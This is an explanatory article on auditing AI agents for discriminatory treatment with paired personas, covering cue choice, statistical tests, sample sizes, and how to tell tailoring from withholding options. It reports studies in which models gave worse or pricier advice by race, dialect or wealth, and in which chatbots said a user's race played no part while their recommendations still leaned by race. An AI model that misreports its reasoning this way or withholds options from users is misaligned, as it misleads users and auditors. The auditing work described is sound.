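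A name can also suggest class and age. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between the callback rate for a name and the education of mothers who chose it. Kline and his colleagues used many more names and found no clear sign that employers treated names associated with the same race and sex differently. So employers seem to have read the names mainly as signals of race and sex. But *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely points to a single attribute. There is also now strong evidence that the choice of cue can change the result when testing language models.

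*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) compared four kinds of demographic cue in 14.8 million prompts. Each prompt asked for advice about health, salary or the law. In one, a user who had been losing weight for two days without explanation asked whether to see a doctor. The model had to answer yes or no, or give a number if the question was about salary. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

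To test whether the models detected a cue, Tonneau and colleagues also had them guess each user's race. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was black when the prompt included a cue that they were.

| Cue | Example | Guessed correctly | What else the cue changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | A memory note that the user is a black man | 99% | Little |
| Name | A memory note that the user's name is Tyrone | 9% to 36%, depending on the list of names | Hints about class |
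| Dialect | The request in African American Vernacular English | 10% | The wording of the request itself |
| Chat history | An earlier chat about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power | Under 2% | Topic and length |

For each prompt, they measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without any cue. They then used a correlation, which is 1 when the movements match perfectly, to check whether two cues moved the answers to the same prompts in the same way. Black and white personas with the same kind of cue had a correlation of about 0.98, so adding a name changed the answers in nearly the same way whichever race the name suggested. Personas of the same race with different kinds of cue had a correlation of only about 0.66.

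Different lists of names gave nearly identical results (0.99), although the lists shared few names. Results from names and stated identities agreed fairly well (0.84). Results from dialect agreed least with those from the other cues (0.49).

The correlation of 0.98 does not mean that the models treated black and white users equally, because it would be 1 even if a model advised every black user to ask for $2,000 less than the matching white user. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the average answers for the two races. In eight of the nine combinations of model and kind of advice, black users got more favourable answers than white users with one cue and less favourable answers with another, with margins of error that did not overlap.

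An auditor who used one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap in 32.4% of cases, and about the direction of the gender gap in 22.6%. These disagreements aren't necessarily errors, since the majority could be wrong. But a disagreement rate of about a third is far too high for an auditor who plans to accuse an operator of discrimination based on a list of names.

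The spread between cues is too large to be chance. In a repeated sample of salary questions, GPT-5.2's average recommendation ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on the cue, while its average for any one cue varied by less than $700 from run to run.

Models respond to the race they infer, which is often not the one the auditor meant to signal. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the inferred race was associated with a difference of about $1,240, and the intended race with about $240. OLMo never guessed from dialect that a user was black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in those of either other model, so it was apparently reacting to the grammar. People who write that way would still get the different answer, so the auditor should report the gap, but as an effect of dialect and not of race in general.

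These were yes-or-no answers and single numbers, and an agent that lists apartments might behave differently. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested longer answers, with six cues, seven models and four writing and advice tasks. Its cues agreed more closely overall, but the choice of cue could still change the conclusion about bias. An audit therefore needs several cues and should report each one separately, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged.

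### Explicit and implicit cues

An *explicit* cue states the trait, while an *implicit* one leaves the model to infer it. Explicit cues are easier to interpret because the model almost certainly detects the trait and little else in the prompt changes. But few people state their race when they ask an agent to book a flight. Implicit cues such as names, dialects and old chats are closer to what an agent really receives, but they also introduce other differences between the personas. A sensible audit uses both kinds. If a gap appears only with the explicit cue, it may affect few real users, and if it appears only with one implicit cue, the cause may be another difference that cue introduced.

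Other details in the persona can also act as cues by accident. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations between users and three small open models. Some users began by stating their age, gender, race or social class. All of them then chatted for six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them stereotypical of a particular group. All three models inferred demographic traits from the stereotypes. For some groups they did so even when the user had said otherwise, so a model could infer that a man who talked about clothing design was a woman.

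An auditor who gives a persona hobbies to make it lifelike may send a second cue that contradicts the intended one. Both personas need the same backstory, and a dull one is safer.

### Varying several traits at once

So far each pair has differed in one trait. A *factorial* design varies several traits independently in the same experiment, so every run provides data on all of them. With 1,200 runs, an auditor who tests race, gender and age separately has 400 runs for each trait, or 200 for each of its two values. If the auditor instead assigns all three traits at random in every run, all 1,200 runs count toward each trait, with about 600 for each value.

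Kline and his colleagues randomised sex, age, club memberships and the pronouns on the résumé, as well as race, in their job applications. Being over 40 lowered an applicant's chance of hearing from an employer by 0.6 percentage points. Sex made no difference on average, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

A factorial design can also show that one trait changes the effect of another. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, the racial gap was 2.3 points for weaker résumés and 4.1 points for stronger ones. Black applicants gained less from being better qualified, which an audit with only weak résumés would have missed. An apartment agent could likewise treat two names differently only when the budget is high.

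If two applicants differ in race, sex and age at once, that pair alone can't show which trait caused a difference in treatment. The auditor can separate the three effects only by averaging over many applications. An auditor who wants a clear example to show an operator still needs some pairs that differ in only one trait. The number of combinations also doubles with each added trait that has two values, so five such traits make 32 personas, and a small audit will have only a handful of runs for each.

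### Checking that the cue arrived

An audit can find equal treatment because the agent never received the cue. October runs AI agents for mental health, coaching and diet. For *Prompt Bias Testing*, published in September 2026, it sent the same questions under two demographic profiles. It collected 1,044 pairs and excluded 221, about a fifth, because changing the profile had not changed the application's input. Another model compared the answers in 821 of the remaining pairs and flagged 6 for human review.

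Keeping the 221 pairs would have made the agents look fairer than the evidence supported, because each pair compared a request with itself. If a fifth of the pairs in an audit are like this, the average gap it measures shrinks by about a fifth. October also warns that its privacy filter may mask demographic details before they reach the model, so some of the pairs it kept may also have carried no cue.

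If the filter also removes real customers' names, equal treatment by name is a true result about the product. It doesn't show how the model would treat a name that the filter missed in an email or an old chat. An operator can check whether the filter removed the testers' names by saving the exact text the model received for each tester and comparing the two copies.

An outside auditor can't see that text. The best substitute is to ask the agent what it knows about the user in a copy of the session, so that the question stays out of the session being audited. A correct reply shows that the agent received the cue. A refusal shows little, because Neplenbroek and colleagues found that some models declined to state a user's traits even though measurements of their internal activity showed that they had kept the information.

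## Telling a real difference from chance

Even when the cue reaches the agent and two personas get different lists, the trait may not have caused the difference. Two people with the same name and budget could send an AI agent the same request a minute apart and get different answers.

One cause is *sampling*. A language model writes its answer in small pieces and usually picks each piece partly at random, so one different word early on can lead to a different search or recommendation. In the Shopify test, Opus 5 departed from its usual medium roast in 2 of its 50 runs, even though the list and the shopper stayed the same.

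When an agent searches the live web, its results can vary for more reasons. Apartments get rented and prices change between requests. A site may list its results in a different order, which affects which ones the agent inspects. Operators also run *A/B tests*, in which one group of users gets a new version of the product and another group gets the old one. Any of these could remove an apartment from one tester's list, so the auditor has to estimate how many missing options to expect by chance.

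### Gross and net differences

Housing researchers had the same problem, and they use two measures to deal with it. The *gross difference* is the share of pairs in which one named side did better. The *net difference* is that share minus the share in which the other side did better. Pitingolo and Ross give both for the rental visits in HUD's 2012 study:

| What the agent did | Minority tester | White tester favoured | Minority tester favoured | Net difference |
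|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told one tester about more units | Black | 27.5% | 18.5% | 9.0 points |
| | Hispanic | 29.1% | 16.2% | 12.8 points |
| | Asian | 27.0% | 18.1% | 8.8 points |
| Showed one tester more units | Black | 16.9% | 14.1% | 2.8 points |
| | Hispanic | 18.9% | 12.9% | 6.0 points |
| | Asian | 20.4% | 14.9% | 5.5 points |

(Some net differences are 0.1 off because of rounding.)

Chance probably accounts for some of the 27.5%, so the figure is not necessarily the share of agents who discriminated against black renters. Agents told the black tester about more units in 18.5% of visits, and few people would attribute all of those to discrimination against white renters.

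*Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* (Turner, Ross and colleagues, 2003) treats the gross difference as an upper bound on discrimination and the net difference as a lower bound. The upper bound is not strict, because chance can also hide discrimination. If an agent meant to keep an apartment from the black tester but someone else rented it before the white tester arrived, the two testers would get the same answer.

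The net difference is a good estimate if agents never favour the minority tester because of race, and if chance favours each side equally often. If agents sometimes favour minority testers because of race, the calculation subtracts those cases as though they were chance, and the estimate is too low.

The 2003 report gave both measures. For the 2012 study, Turner and colleagues put more weight on the net difference, because 25 years of analysis had suggested that gross differences include a lot of random variation. The choice matters most for house sales, where the gross difference was often 30 to 40 points higher than the net one. Pitingolo and Ross considered whether agents steered white buyers away from certain homes, which would make the net difference too low. They concluded that such steering was far too rare to explain a gap of that size.

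### When the net difference hides mistreatment

Suppose an AI agent leaves nursing jobs out of the man's list in 30 of 100 pairs and engineering jobs out of the woman's list in 30 other pairs. An auditor who compares only the number of jobs finds that the man and the woman each got the longer list 30 times. The net difference is zero, even though 60 lists left out jobs that the user might have wanted.

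In HUD's 2001 rental tests with Asian and Pacific Islander testers, the white tester did better on at least one point and the Asian tester on none in 21.5% of tests, about the same rate as for black and Hispanic renters. But agents seemed to favour Asian testers when deciding how many homes to show, and the overall net difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues warned in 2003 that individual agents may still have discriminated even when the net difference was close to zero.

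An auditor with a benchmark list can avoid some of this cancelling by calculating a net difference for each important option. In the example, the difference would be 30 points in favour of women for nursing jobs and 30 points in favour of men for engineering jobs.

### Sending a third tester

In 2001, HUD tried to measure chance directly, on the advice of a National Academy of Sciences workshop. In trials in Baltimore and Miami, three testers visited each agent. In half of the tests, a white tester went first, then two minority testers. In the other half, a minority tester went first, then two white testers. If an agent treated the two testers of the same race differently, race could not be the reason.

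A technical annex to HUD's *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* gives preliminary results. On most measures, agents favoured the minority tester about as often as chance would predict, judging by how differently they treated testers of the same race. This supports using the net difference. But two results for black and white renters do not fit:

| What the agent did | White tester favoured | Black tester favoured | Same-race testers treated differently |
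|---|---|---|---|
| Said the advertised unit was available | 8.5% | 7.0% | 12.7% |
| Invited the tester to fill out an application | 10.6% | 24.6% | 15.5% |

When inviting testers to apply, agents favoured black testers more often than chance seems to explain, so a net difference would subtract too much here. But for the advertised unit, agents favoured the black tester in 7.0% of comparisons, less often than they gave different answers to two testers of the same race (12.7%). HUD suggests that fair housing enforcement may make agents more careful when a black and a white customer visit one soon after the other. An AI agent that handles each account separately could not adjust in this way, because it would have no information linking the two requests.

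Turner and colleagues concluded in 2003 that most or all of the treatment favouring minority testers was random, but they called this preliminary. Each comparison had only about 70 tests. HUD's *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* (2005), an online summary of the study, notes that a net difference in a sample of that size must be about 10 points or more to be statistically significant. The trials could therefore have missed a fair amount of systematic favouring.

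### Identical accounts

Chance is easier to measure online, because a program can send two identical requests at the same moment. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues did this for 16 shopping and travel sites in spring 2014. They paid 300 people to run searches through a server the researchers controlled. Whenever someone searched, the server sent the same search from two browsers with no history.

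The two clean browsers were an *identical-persona control*, a pair of testers with the same persona, so any difference between their results was noise. If the real user's results differed from a clean browser's by more than this noise, the site was probably personalising them. On the travel site Orbitz, the average overlap in hotel results was 0.85 on the Jaccard index, both between the two clean browsers and between a real user and a clean browser. Without the control, an auditor might have mistaken this noise for personalisation.

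Hannak and colleagues found evidence of personalisation on nine of the sites. In one case, the site showed a hotel room at $565 to both clean browsers and at $633 to the user. Differences were more common for real users than for the clean browsers, but the researchers could not say that personalisation had caused any particular difference, including this one.

They also created artificial accounts to find out which user details mattered, such as browser or operating system. On Expedia, the control result was puzzling because two accounts that both reported using Windows 7 had an overlap of only 0.4, while a Windows 7 account and a Windows XP account had an overlap of 0.9.

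Expedia was running an A/B test that sorted users into three groups according to a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser, and showed each group different hotels. Hannak and colleagues checked this by using an account and deleting its cookies after every search. The account's results matched those of one group 62% of the time, another 21% and the third 9%. Two of the three groups saw more expensive hotels near the top. Expedia later confirmed that it ran many such tests.

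If the Windows XP account had been the only one in a different test group, researchers without a control would have attributed the difference to the operating system. More searches would not have corrected the mistake, because an account usually stayed in its group for weeks. An auditor who sends an AI agent 500 requests from the same two accounts could likewise measure the difference between two test groups 500 times. It is safer to use many accounts and assign each one a persona at random.

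### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has 200 pairs of testers ask an AI agent for flights. The auditor chooses the cheapest suitable flight as the key option in advance, then records which testers the agent tells about it.

| | B hears about it | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A hears about it** | 112 | 46 |
| **A does not** | 22 | 20 |

The gross difference is 23% (46 ÷ 200) in favour of A and 11% (22 ÷ 200) in favour of B, so the net difference is 12 percentage points in favour of A.

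In 132 pairs, both testers or neither heard about the flight, so those pairs don't show which side the agent favours. The other 68 do. If the persona made no difference, each of these would be like a coin toss, and about 34 would favour each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With b pairs favouring A and c favouring B, the statistic is:

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (46 − 22)² ÷ (46 + 22) = 8.47

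Chance alone would produce a value of 8.47 or more about 0.4% of the time, so p is about 0.004. The margin of error is about 8 points, which puts the true net difference between 4 and 20 points.

For small samples, HUD recommends the closely related sign test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly. It also notes that there is no point in testing whether a gross difference is above zero, because a single case shows that it is.

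The auditor then runs 200 pairs in which both testers have the same persona. The testers disagree in 52 pairs, 25 in favour of the first tester and 27 in favour of the second. That is 26% of pairs, compared with 34% when the personas differ, so most of the disagreement in the audit is noise.

The imbalance is not due to chance, because noise favours the two personas almost equally. In the control, McNemar's statistic is only 0.08. Chance would put about 26 of the 200 pairs in A's favour, and the audit found 46. The extra 20 pairs are 10% of the total, which is close to the net difference of 12 points.

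The auditor has good evidence that the agent offers A the cheapest flight more often because of the persona. But the auditor can't tell which 20 or so of the 46 pairs the persona affected, so no single pair is a safe example to publish without further tests.

### How many pairs an audit needs

The number of pairs depends on how often the testers disagree and how small a net difference the auditor wants to detect. If d is the share of pairs that disagree and δ is the net difference, both written as fractions, then:

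pairs needed = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² ÷ δ²

The 1.96 means that the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called its *power*. With d at 0.34, detecting a difference of 12 points takes about 183 pairs. Detecting a difference of 3 points, a quarter of the size, takes about 2,960 pairs, or about 16 times as many.

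Reducing the noise also lowers the number of pairs needed. If the auditor gives both testers the same saved list of flights and disagreement falls to 20%, about 1,740 pairs are enough to detect a 3-point difference. However, the audit then no longer covers the agent's own search.

Even in a large study, a small difference can depend on how the results are weighted. In about 1,700 visits in 2012, the share in which housing agents showed more units to the white tester was 2.8 percentage points higher than the share in which they showed more to the black tester. When Pitingolo and Ross reweighted the results to reflect where homes were available, the difference fell to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

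### Timing, repeats and many comparisons

Housing testers must visit an office one after the other, but software testers can send their requests at the same moment, which removes most of the noise from changing stock and prices. If the agent can handle only one request at a time, the auditor should randomize which persona goes first. When the auditor supplies the options, both testers in a pair should get them in the same order, and each new pair should get a new order.

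Tests of AI agents cost little, so an auditor can repeat one request thousands of times. This measures precisely how the agent handles that request, such as one for flights from Chicago to Denver, but reveals little about how it handles requests for hotels or jobs. Repeats also tend to give similar results, so each adds less information than a new request would. Suppose an auditor runs 20 requests 10 times each, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.2. The 200 pairs then provide only as much information as 200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71, independent pairs.

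Repeating each request is still useful for finding differences that cancel out across requests. An agent might favour A in 40 of 50 repeats of a hotel request and favour B in 40 of 50 repeats of a flight request. The average difference is zero, but neither result is plausibly due to chance. Housing researchers could rarely check for this because a rental agent would become suspicious well before 50 visits.

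An auditor who compares enough options will find a difference by chance. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold for each to 0.25%. In the worked example, the difference for the cheapest flight has a p-value of about 0.4%. It passes the 5% threshold, which applies because the auditor chose that option beforehand, but it would have failed the 0.25% threshold if the auditor had picked it as the most striking of 20 options.

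HUD's 2001 tests covered 14 kinds of treatment for renters and 15 for buyers. Turner and colleagues combined them into overall measures, one of which was based on a ranking of the kinds of treatment by importance. They set the ranking without using the results, so they could not choose one that made the differences look larger or smaller.

### An audit of ten personas

In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026), Jack, Lehman and colleagues measured both noise and persona effects in the same audit. They wrote 10 personas, including a solo founder in the United States and a small-business owner in London, and gave them the same 8 requests for product recommendations. They ran each combination 10 times on GPT-5.4 mini at each of two levels of reasoning effort. They ran only 4 of the requests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 2,000 runs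 across both models.

To measure noise, the researchers split each persona's 10 runs into two halves and compared the brands the model recommended in each half. They then compared the brands it recommended to different personas. The table shows the average overlap, measured by the Jaccard index.

| Model | Same persona | Different personas | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | 0.47 | 0.35 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.09) |
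| GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | 0.51 | 0.34 | −0.16 (−0.19 to −0.14) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.42 | 0.22 | −0.20 (−0.26 to −0.16) |

Changing the persona clearly changed the recommendations. But even when the runs for a single persona were split into two groups, only about half of the brands recommended appeared in both. Without this same-persona control, an auditor who saw an overlap of 0.35 between two personas would greatly overestimate the effect of the persona.

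Jack and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole requests, to allow for the similarity between repeats of the same request. The interval for Sonnet is the least reliable because it is based on only four requests, which is very few for this method.

The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the same-persona figures compare two sets of 5 runs while the other figures compare two sets of 10. Ten runs usually reveal more of a model's regular suggestions than five, so the same-persona overlap would probably have been higher with sets of 10. If so, the persona has a larger effect than the table shows.

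Up to 75% of the mid-market brands changed with the persona, compared with 20% to 29% of the market leaders. But Jack and colleagues had too little data to measure how much the mid-market brands varied when the persona stayed the same. Some of the 75% is surely noise, and much of it could be.

Noise also differed between personas. The overlap between runs with the same persona was 0.65 for an American online retailer but only 0.27 for a German finance manager, perhaps because the retailer's description fits a narrower set of products. An auditor should therefore run an identical-persona control for each persona in a pair, since a control with only the retailer would make normal variation in the finance manager's results look suspicious.

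All four authors work for Unusual, an AI brand-visibility company, and their paper advises brands to write separate marketing material for different kinds of buyer. The result suits the company's business, which is a reason to want a replication. It is still plausible, because a solo founder and a procurement executive at a large company need different software, but that difference in needs also means the result is not evidence that the models withheld anything.

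### What a null result rules out

An audit that finds no significant difference can only show that any difference is probably smaller than some limit. Suppose 34% of 200 pairs disagree, as in the worked example, but the net difference is only 2 points. The margin of error is still about 8 points, so the agent could be favouring A by as much as 10 points or B by as much as 6. The operator could not conclude from this audit that the agent treats everyone equally.

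In HUD's 2000 study, far fewer differences were statistically significant in individual cities than in the country as a whole. HUD had to explain to readers that this did not mean the cities had less discrimination. There were about 70 tests of each kind in a city, compared with between 700 and 1,200 nationally.

A perfect score doesn't rule out failures. Suppose an auditor is testing for an error that should never happen, such as telling one persona that no flights exist when there are several. If the error appears in none of 300 independent trials, its true rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time. At that rate, an agent that handles a million requests would give 10,000 false answers. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit on the error rate.

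A null result also covers only the traits and requests the auditor tested. Hannak and colleagues say they could detect personalisation but could not show that a site had none, because it might have used a detail they did not vary.

A null result is more convincing if the same audit detects a difference that is known to exist. The travel site Cheaptickets openly offered discounts to members, and Hannak and colleagues' test detected them. Logged-in accounts saw different prices for about 5% of hotels, $12 lower on average. An auditor of an AI agent could include a pair of testers with budgets of $150 and $300 and check that the agent tells the one with the larger budget about more expensive flights. If the audit misses that difference, its other null results are very weak evidence that the agent treats users alike.

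## When a different answer is legitimate tailoring

Statistics can show whether a persona changed what an AI agent offered, but not whether the change was wrong. Good advisers give different people different answers. A travel agent who recommends the same flight to a student and an executive may be serving one of them poorly.

This is the most serious objection to paired audits, and it rests on three premises:

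1. A good adviser looks for what suits the customer, which may differ from what the customer's words literally ask for.
2. What suits a customer depends on needs, means and tastes that few people spell out in a request.
3. The trait that differs between the two personas is evidence about those needs, means or tastes.

A good adviser who learns the trait will sometimes answer the same request with different options, so a difference between two testers' lists doesn't show that the adviser wronged either of them. Running more pairs doesn't resolve this, because legitimate tailoring would also produce a large and consistent difference.

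*Tailoring* means changing the offer because of a user's real needs or stated wishes. To tell it apart from withholding, an auditor can look for cases that tailoring doesn't explain, such as when the trait has nothing to do with the request, the user has already said exactly what they want, or the agent has offered something that suits nobody. The auditor can also check whether the agent told the user what it left out and why, because even well-meant tailoring can be mistaken, and users can't correct a mistake they don't know about.

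### Users who want tailoring

*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) points out that an instruction such as "buy me headphones" gives an agent very little information. A graduate student may need a cheap pair sturdy enough for the bus, while a consultant may want a pair that blocks out noise on long flights. If the agent knows this and still gives them the same list, it fails to use what they told it.

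A model can sometimes tailor its answer usefully without being told anything about the user. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks what "color" a football is. The spelling suggests an American, so the best answer is brown. Someone who writes "colour" probably means a black and white one.

Jin and colleagues hold that such tailoring is neither good nor bad in itself. They propose judging each case by whether the tailored answer does more good than the general one, whether using the trait breaks a law, and whether users know about the tailoring and accept it. By these standards, they approve of the football answer. They consider it harmful to tailor educational help to a user's social class, and they consider it a mixed case when answers please people who believe misinformation but are bad for society.

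Identical answers can also be a failure. If an agent gives the same five hotels to a wheelchair user and to someone who can walk, and only two have step-free access, the wheelchair user has only two usable options. *PersEvalBench* (2026) treats both too little and too much personalisation as errors. It tests whether models that grade other models' answers can recognise both, which matters to any auditor who uses a model to grade.

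Even an answer to a user who gives no personal details may not be neutral. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots to recommend American universities. When students did not mention their race, the chatbots recommended universities with about the same share of white students as those they recommended to white users. A rule against ever using race would leave white students with recommendations that already fit them, while other students who wanted their background taken into account would get no tailoring.

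### Making the trait irrelevant

The objection that different answers are legitimate tailoring is weakest when the trait that differs between the personas reveals nothing useful about what the user wants. Auditors can choose requests that meet this condition. For example, a user's religion has no bearing on which plumber can come tonight, so if the agent suggests different plumbers to two personas who differ only in religion, the difference has no obvious justification.

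*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that remember their users, separates two ways an assistant can misuse a user's profile. In one, it brings in the profile when the request has nothing to do with it. In the other, it uses the profile when the request only looks related, as when a keen marathon runner asks for shoes for a friend who has never run. The second kind is the harder test because the profile seems relevant.

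Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, found that irrelevant memories often interfere with how a model interprets what the user wants. Having the model reason about whether a memory was relevant before using it fixed 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a large commercial assistant. So an agent may be able to ignore irrelevant traits and still tailor its answers.

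When an AI agent might use a trait to guess a relevant fact, the auditor can state that fact directly, as the housing audits did with the testers' finances. Even then, Ondrich and colleagues found that estate agents were more likely to show black customers a house if it cost less than the one the customer had asked about. They found no such pattern for white customers.

An estate agent might call this tailoring to the customer's budget. Economists call it *statistical discrimination*, which means treating a person according to a belief about the average member of their group. US housing law forbids it on grounds of race even when the belief is accurate. Ondrich and colleagues inferred the agents' beliefs from the houses the agents showed, so the evidence for those beliefs is indirect. But the customers had the same finances and made the same request, so they gave the agents no individual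 reason to treat them differently.

Wealth is harder to make irrelevant because it limits what people can buy, but an agent may exaggerate that limit. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), the universities that the model Mistral recommended to students with lower-class profiles had a reputation score 41% lower than those it recommended to students with upper-class profiles. Cost could justify some of the gap, but many leading universities offer scholarships. An auditor could state in both requests that the student qualifies for full financial aid. If the gap remained, cost would not explain it.

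### Letting the user state the goal

A user who asks for the cheapest flight has said what they want, so the agent doesn't need to infer it from their salary. If it offers a richer user more expensive flights anyway, it has replaced that user's goal with its own.

A paired-persona audit works only if the request is precise. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a column on a different test of AI travel agents, objected that the researchers had equated the best flight with the cheapest. On a route such as New York to Mumbai, the more expensive flight is sometimes better, and a well-off traveller may be more willing to pay extra for a preferred airline. The objection is fair when a user asks for a "good" flight, but it is much weaker when the user asks for the lowest total fare on 14 January, with one bag, on any airline and at any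 hour.

An auditor can check the wording by giving the request and the list of flights to several people who know nothing about the persona. If they all pick the same flight, the request is clear enough. The agent may still add that a nonstop flight costs only $12 more, which is helpful advice as long as the answer also includes the cheapest flight.

### Dominated options

A *dominated option* is worse than another available option, whatever the user's tastes. The other option is at least as good in every respect that a user could care about, and better in at least one.

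Suppose two websites sell the same airline seat with the same refund terms, one for $210 and the other for $240. If an agent offers a student the $210 ticket and an executive only the $240 one, the executive's wealth can't justify the difference. The executive may not miss the extra $30 but gets nothing for it. A $600 business-class seat is different, because some people would gladly pay for the extra comfort.

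The auditor can apply this test without knowing the user's preferences. For this reason, Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used it in *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* to compare the advice that men and women got in Hong Kong.

Few pairs of real products differ in only one respect. Two flights may differ in departure time, legroom or loyalty points, and any of these could be worth the extra money to somebody. An auditor with a fixed catalogue can solve this by planting duplicates that differ only in price. Even if the auditor finds no dominated options, the agent could still be hiding good options that nothing else on the list dominates.

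### Telling users what is missing

An agent that shortens a list of forty flights to five can't describe every flight it left out, but it can say that it omitted the cheapest, at $91, because it departs at 5 a.m. The user can then overrule it. If the agent instead left out economy seats because it assumed a rich user wouldn't want one, saying so would let the user correct the assumption.

Kantharuban and colleagues tested whether chatbots disclose using a user's race to make recommendations. They sent about 120,000 requests to seven chatbots, asking them to recommend universities, or neighbourhoods in three American cities. Some users stated their race, some wrote in a dialect, and some mentioned something that people associate with a racial group, such as volunteering for a particular organisation. The researchers then asked each chatbot whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations.

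They measured the average share of people of the user's own race at the recommended places. The table gives some of the results for universities.

| User and model | Model said race mattered | Model said it did not | User gave no sign of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, GPT-4o | 28.3% | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| Black, GPT-4o mini | 29.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Hispanic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.4% | 12.8% | 9.7% |
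| Hispanic, Llama 3.1 405B | 44.7% | 10.1% | 5.8% |

The denials were partly informative, since the models mostly admitted to using race when it had changed the list a lot. But in three of these four rows, the list still leaned toward the user's race when the model said race had played no part. For black users of GPT-4o mini, the denials were accurate on average. These figures can't show that any single denial was false.

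The models usually acknowledged using race when a black or Hispanic user had stated it. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" is arguably asking for advice that takes race into account, and historically black colleges are a reasonable suggestion. When users only hinted at their race, the models acknowledged using it at most 7.7% of the time. These users most need to be told, because they may not have meant to bring race into the request.

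Even tailoring that users want can narrow their options too far. When users said they were black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods where only 7.8% of the cities' black residents lived.

Disclosure does not always make withholding an option legitimate. An estate agent who openly withholds a house from a customer because of her race is still breaking the law. The auditor also still needs the benchmark list to check what the AI agent says it left out.

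### Dearer options for richer users

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents use information about a person's wealth, the case where tailoring and withholding are hardest to separate. The study covered about 325,000 trials on 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families.

The researchers built 32 personas, all named Alex, from five traits with two values each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Sixteen personas were rich and sixteen lived from one pay cheque to the next. Each rich persona had a poor partner with the same other four traits.

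The agents chose from three fixed catalogues of 200 options each:

- flights from Denver to Chicago, at $91 to $883
- health insurance plans in one Colorado postcode, at $85 to $1,350 a month
- doctoral programmes in computer science, from a net cost of $61,000 a year to a net payment of $20,000

Because prices were the same for everyone, a shop could not cause a gap by charging rich users more, but in ordinary use it might. Alavi and Nozari had a buying agent talk to a seller's agent, and found that another model could estimate from the conversation the most the shopper would pay. When the buying agent had only a description of the shopper, the estimates rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar the shopper was willing to pay.

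Priyanshu and colleagues used four kinds of request. For flights, the user asked for any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, or one under $200. Each request began with one of five neutral openings, such as a remark about needing to decide soon. The agent searched the catalogue and submitted five recommendations with prices and reasons.

The researchers also varied how the agent could learn about the user:

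| Source of information | Versions tested |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The full profile in the agent's instructions | 1 |
| A tool for looking up each trait | 6: all traits available, or one of the five blocked |
| An inbox of ten emails | 6: the agent could open 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or all 10 |

The inbox had two emails about each trait, with the same subject lines for rich and poor users. In one email about taxes, the rich user had capital gains of $847,000 and the poor user had wages of $31,400.

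Crossing 20 requests for each of 32 personas with 13 versions that have some access to the user, 3 catalogues and 13 models gives 324,480 trials. The remaining trials use the version with no personal information.

Agents could ignore the user's profile, but when they had the tool, 12 of the 13 models looked up the user's finances in at least 87% of trials. The table shows how much more the five recommendations cost, on average, for rich personas than for poor ones.

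| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Too few valid trials |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every catalogue where they had enough valid trials. GPT-5-nano looked up users' finances in 87% of trials but barely used them when choosing flights, so an agent that looks up a user's finances does not necessarily act on them.

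OpenAI replied that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

### Which users the agents treated differently

Compared with trials in which they had no personal information, the agents recommended flights that cost $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor ones. For insurance, they recommended policies that cost $172 more for rich users and $14 less for poor ones.

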